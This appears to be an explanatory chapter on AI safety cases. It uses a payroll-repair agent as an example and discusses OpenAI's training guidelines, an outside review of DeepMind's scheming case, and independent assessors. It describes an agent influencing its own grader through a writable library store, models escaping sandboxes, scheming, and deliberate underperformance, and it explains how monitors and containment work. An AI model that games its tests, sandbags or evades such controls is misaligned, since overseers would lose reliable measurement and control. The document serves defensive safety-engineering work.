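A model changes during training and may finish more capable than any model that tested the sandbox beforehand. A developer can save the model at regular intervals and have each saved version attack a copy of the sandbox. If one finds a way out that earlier versions missed, the developer should pause training, repair the flaw, and test the repair before resuming. The intervals need to be short, because a model that improves quickly could gain the ability to escape between tests.

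## Writing the argument and having it reviewed

A safety case combines the evidence about separation into one written argument that other people can check and challenge. For the payroll agent, this argument could be only a few pages long.

### A safety case for the payroll agent

The company begins with the decision that the case supports, which is whether the agent may repair the live payroll program. The top claim is:

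"For six months from signing, version 4 of the agent causes a wrong payment in fewer than one in a hundred released repairs, provided that it works in its sandbox with the listed tools and that a second engineer and the payroll manager approve each release."

The company defines a wrong payment as one that differs by a cent or more from the amount its pay rules require. It also states that the claim doesn't cover other hazards, such as the agent leaking salaries or crashing the system on payday. These could do serious harm without causing a wrong payment, so they need separate arguments.

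The direct evidence is that none of the 400 trials on old faults produced a wrong payment. Five sub-claims about separation explain why a reader can trust that result and expect it to hold in use. Each sub-claim has at least one defeater, which is what assurance engineers call a doubt that would invalidate the argument if true.

| Sub-claim | Main evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Grading: the agent can affect its score only through the repair it submits | The map of indirect reach, and a script that tries to write to the grader before each run | The agent can write to something else that the grader uses |
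| Secrecy: the agent has never seen the hidden tests or expected payments | The access table, and a search of the sandbox for answers before each run | An old copy of the tests survives in the code's history |
| Release: only a program that passed the tests and that two people approved can go live | Matching fingerprints, and a drill in which the broker refused an unapproved program | An old administrator account can change the live service directly |
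| Response: if the agent gets past a control, someone stops it before the next salary payment | Timed drills and a monthly test of the automatic stop | Some of the agent's sessions are outside the monitor's coverage |
| Independence: no single failure or stolen password defeats both the grader's protection and the release gate | The table of shared components, and separate administrator logins | The layers share a component that nobody listed |

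The company still has to explain how the evidence supports each sub-claim. For grading, it could argue that the score depends on the grader's code, its libraries, the expected payments and the submitted repair, and that the agent can write only to the repair. The repaired program runs in its own sandbox and returns a list of payments in a fixed format, which the grader compares with the expected payments. The agent can therefore change its score only by changing the payments the program returns, which are what the company wants to measure.

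An engineer can challenge any sentence in this argument. For example, a malformed list of payments might crash, or even take control of, the program that reads it. The company should add that doubt to the table and test for it.

Larger cases often use a diagram. In Goal Structuring Notation, each claim sits in a box and branches into narrower claims until every branch ends in a reference to data or results. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this notation. A diagram makes unsupported claims easier to spot, but a table is probably enough for five sub-claims.

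### The sub-claim that carries most weight

Suppose the company is 95 percent confident in each of the five sub-claims. Its confidence that all five are true could be as low as 75 percent, and would be about 77 percent if the doubts were independent. There may therefore be a 25 percent chance that the argument has a flaw. This isn't the agent's chance of exceeding the limit, since the agent may work well even if a sub-claim is false.

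This arithmetic treats the sub-claims alike, but the one about grading matters most. The sandbox and the release gate still work if the automatic stop fails. But if the agent could have altered its score, the company no longer has a reliable measurement of how often the agent's repairs cause wrong payments. The two approvers can't make up for this because they rely on the test results too, since few people can tell from reading a patch that it will round overtime wrongly for one group of night workers.

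The company should therefore decide in advance to withdraw the case if anyone finds a route, apart from the submitted repair, by which the agent could have influenced the grader during the 400 trials. The library store was such a route. The company would withdraw the case even if nobody could show that the agent had used the route. The agent would stop work on the live program, and staff would check its released repairs by hand. The company would have to close the route and run the trials again before signing a new case.

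Other findings warrant a suspension. If the monitor stops for a day, the agent can wait until the monitor is working again, and the trials remain valid.

Some doubts will remain, such as whether next year's faults will resemble the old ones. The company should name a person to accept each remaining risk and record why. Feakins and colleagues call this person the risk owner. At the payroll company, the risk owner should be someone who answers for wrong payments, not the engineer who wants to use the agent.

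### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The guidelines cover only such runs, so they would apply to training the model behind the payroll agent but not to the company's use of it.

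The technical guidelines have three pillars:

- Alignment training aims to avoid teaching the model to misbehave. AI agents and people look for tasks that reward cheating and repair them. Developers also track whether the model recognises tests, and set thresholds that block progress if it does so too often.
- Containment covers the sandbox and the research infrastructure that hosts it. Developers attack both, using saved versions of the model in training.
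- Monitoring aims to catch known kinds of misaligned behaviour. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the affected run pauses automatically.

Under the rules 卜 describes in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, another team member writes a dissent report, looking for holes in the safety case and independently estimating the risk. The training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. Auditors need enough access to check that the case is valid. The developer also prepares a plan for pausing all related runs if a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case.

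As with AI reviewers, giving each leader a veto is safer than taking a majority vote. But the leaders all read the same document, so an omission can mislead all of them. The dissent report is the best protection against this, provided its writer can inspect the systems as well as the text. The report would be more independent if its writer came from a team with no stake in the run.

The guidelines also cover investigations of serious misalignment. To find the cause, researchers repeat parts of the training with selected elements changed, and the developer then publishes its conclusions. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that developers should be able to trace every use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or grading other models' work. Without such a record, a developer could retire the model and keep relying on scores it produced.

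OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult because of the complexity that emerges at each new level of AI capability. Some parts of a case are harder to make rigorous than others. Nobody can reliably predict what a new model will try, but checking whether a grader takes its libraries from a store the model can write to is ordinary engineering, so a developer can already hold that part of the case to a stricter standard.

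### An outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) shows what outsiders can find with little help from the developer. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months reviewing a safety case that Google DeepMind had published about its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind clarified the top claim before the project began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers otherwise worked from public documents.

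The DeepMind case concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers don't intend. DeepMind argues that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, meaning a basic understanding of its own circumstances. If Gemini lacks either ability, it can't cause severe harm by scheming. The evidence that it lacks one or both comes from tests on substitute tasks.

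Barrett and colleagues used a method called Assurance 2.0, which requires reviewers to look for doubts that could overturn the conclusion. They first read the case separately to avoid influencing one another. They then checked its scope and logic, worked out for themselves how the model might cause harm, and weighed the evidence. Finally, they wrote three counter-cases, structured arguments that the safety case does not justify deployment.

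Many of the problems the reviewers found were in the top claim. The case didn't define severe harm, so they had to define it themselves: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. They couldn't tell whether the claim covered the model alone or also its tools and memory. "Internal deployment" might mean use by DeepMind's staff or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The case also gave no period of validity, although the developer was working to improve some of the abilities whose absence made the model safe.

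The reviewers also disputed the theory that severe harm requires stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a bad software release sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. Neither failure required stealth, because the faulty changes had privileged access and ordinary controls failed to stop them. The Knight loss is below the reviewers' threshold for severe harm, but the CrowdStrike failure meets it, since they cite an estimate of at least $2 billion in losses in the UK alone.

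To weigh the evidence, Barrett and colleagues asked whether each test result was more likely if a claim was true than if it was false. They judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini can't match top humans at stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it can't match them in actual use. The tests also couldn't rule out that the model had deliberately underperformed.

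Barrett and colleagues judged DeepMind's case by the standards for a deployment decision, although they couldn't establish whether DeepMind had used it for one or had written it as research. Some of the evidence they found missing may exist inside the company. They also praised the case as unusually explicit about its structure and weaknesses, and attributed its gaps to the state of the field.

One round of review took about four person-months, so a developer that releases a new model every few weeks would have to involve reviewers well before the model is finished. With closer contact, Barrett and colleagues could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing descriptions of the system and its hazards.

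The payroll company can use a counter-case. A reviewer might argue that the agent could exceed the limit even if all five sub-claims were true, because a new tax law could create faults unlike any of the 400 in the trials. The company could respond by ending the safety case whenever the pay rules change.

Barrett and colleagues also recommend a no-blame culture in which the organisation is the author of its safety cases. OpenAI's guidelines instead make senior leaders directly responsible for the case and for the response to incidents, and include this in their performance reviews. That may make leaders more careful, but it also gives them a reason to keep doubtful incidents out of the record. A developer that adopts this rule should make sure staff can report incidents without going through the leader concerned.

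### Whether frontier safety cases follow the methods they cite

Feakins and colleagues, whose complaints about last-minute testing and missing arguments apply to much of this work, also question how AI researchers justify safety cases. The researchers usually point to the success of safety cases in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. That success is a reason to expect safety cases to work for AI only if the researchers also adopt those industries' methods, including the hazard analysis and engineering decisions behind the written document.

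Hazard analysis is their main example. Engineers list possible sources of harm, estimate the likelihood and severity of each, reduce the risks they can, and record who accepted the rest. Some AI work instead starts with a threshold for catastrophe, such as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal counts as a hazard only when it could do that much harm. In the payroll program, a rounding error is a hazard even before it underpays anyone, and the company wants to find it then.

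*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), one of the works criticised, can answer part of this criticism. It says that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and it includes design, training and safeguards in development. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that the paper briefly discusses safety throughout a system's life. OpenAI's guidelines go further and call for a case before training continues. But a separate case for each stage could still miss problems that carry over from one stage to the next, such as a model learning in training to cheat in its later tests.

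Feakins and colleagues also concede that some established methods won't transfer to AI. They expect formal proof to be difficult for large neural networks, and AI lacks the industry standards that engineers in other fields use to derive safety requirements.

Barrett and colleagues support the main criticism. In one of their counter-cases, they argue that tests of the finished product are never enough on their own in aviation, nuclear power or medical devices, and that developers also need evidence about their processes and organisation. For the payroll company, that evidence could include a record of every change to the grader's permissions, since a test on release day can't show who had access during the previous six months.

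### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

A safety case can show that a risk is below a limit, but someone has to choose the limit. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object to AI developers making that choice. They draw on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found risk analysis for nuclear power. Starr thought that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate risks, and elected representatives and regulators should decide which ones society will accept. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about one death a year per 10,000 people, similar to the risks people accept in everyday life.

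Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies of "safety revisionism", meaning that they keep the vocabulary of safety engineering while weakening its content. They criticise Google DeepMind's safety framework for setting a target on the basis of a safety case. In established practice, the target comes first and the case shows that the system meets it. A developer that derives the target from its own case can choose one that the system already meets. They also object to claims that leave key terms and acceptable probabilities undefined, such as the claim that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe".

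The paper is mainly about military uses of AI, but the objection also applies to the payroll company. If the company releases 200 repairs a year, its 1 percent limit allows nearly two that cause wrong payments. The company chose that limit, but its employees would be the ones underpaid. They might prefer a stricter limit or guaranteed compensation within a day.

One reply is that governments have begun to decide which risks matter. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* takes its definitions of catastrophic and systemic risk from California's law on frontier AI and the EU AI Act. This answers part of the objection, but defining a harm doesn't settle how likely it is allowed to be.

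Under British safety regulation, risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means a risk owner may stop reducing a risk when the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Operators in established industries therefore have some discretion, but regulators oversee how they use it.

In earlier work, DeepMind said that society should decide which harms count as severe. This is close to Khlaaf and Myers West's view, but it left reviewers with a claim they couldn't check. Barrett and colleagues reply that until society agrees on a definition, the developer has to state the scale of harm its case covers. This seems the most workable answer for now. The developer should publish its limit, name who set it and invite the people who bear the risk to challenge it.

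### Who can stop a release

A safety case has little effect if the person who wants the release can overrule everyone who doubts it. OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group may review decisions to move a model to the next stage, and that a board committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the company's nonprofit parent, may oversee those decisions.

That committee can require safety measures, up to halting a release, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the trial between Elon Musk and Sam Altman that it had delayed releases. Such testimony is better evidence of independence than an organisation chart, because a company might override a veto the first time a committee uses it.

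Other developers have similar arrangements. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), Anthropic escalated high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, while Google DeepMind relied on internal councils.

Reporting lines matter too, because a risk assessor who reported to the manager of a delayed product would have more reason to soften a finding. In August 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had divided the work of its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said the research leaders concerned all report to its head of safety, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

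At the payroll company, the head of internal audit could hold the veto and report to the board. Only the board could reverse the decision, and it would have to record its reasons.

### What outside assessors can see and publish

Outside review of AI developers is still mostly voluntary, though Illinois is due to require independent audits from 2028. OpenAI and other companies have signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says its new agreements with four outside assessors support its commitment under the accord to have its safety controls independently assessed.

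OpenAI signed those agreements on 16 November 2026. thezvi sets out the terms:

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with selected models and data |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run; the scope of a second assessment, on monitoring, is not yet settled |
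| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks at first, with no public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

Apollo's agreement has the most detailed rules on publication. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. These terms are better than those of the summer's pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring, under which the evaluators couldn't independently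 disclose what OpenAI had removed.

Critics compare the agreements with a September promise by Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that assessors would have "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had recently fired from its safety staff, called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back.

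OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. thezvi welcomes the agreements as a first step but notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI decides much of what the assessors may investigate. The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI, but METR's own standard supports the criticism. METR said in October that independent researchers would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's first assessment is narrower than METR proposed.

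The criticism about access seems right for a safety case that depends on separation. An assessor that sees only selected models, data and staff can find flaws in what it sees, but can't confirm that nothing important is missing. A developer that selects the evidence can influence the verdict much as a model could by editing its test results. The assessments can still be valuable for narrower claims. METR, for example, can set its own priorities within the training run, so it may find failures that OpenAI didn't think to look for.

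Full access would give assessors more material than they could easily review themselves. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident spent six days at OpenAI and had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones quotes one of them, Greenblatt, as saying that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. If an assessor's agents run on the developer's models, the review also shares a component with the system it examines. Assessors therefore need more time and people as well as more access.

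The payroll company can avoid the main problems by agreeing these terms before an outside review begins:

- The reviewer chooses which releases, logs and test runs to examine. If one of 50 releases skipped an approval, a reviewer who picks ten at random has a 20 percent chance of seeing it. If the company picks the ten, the chance may be zero.
- The reviewer can speak to any employee in confidence.
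- The company can remove passwords and personal data from the published report, but the reviewer can state what kind of information is missing and whether it affects the conclusion.
- The company pays the same fee whatever the reviewer finds.
- The reviewer checks whether staff follow the procedures in the safety case, and reports to the board.
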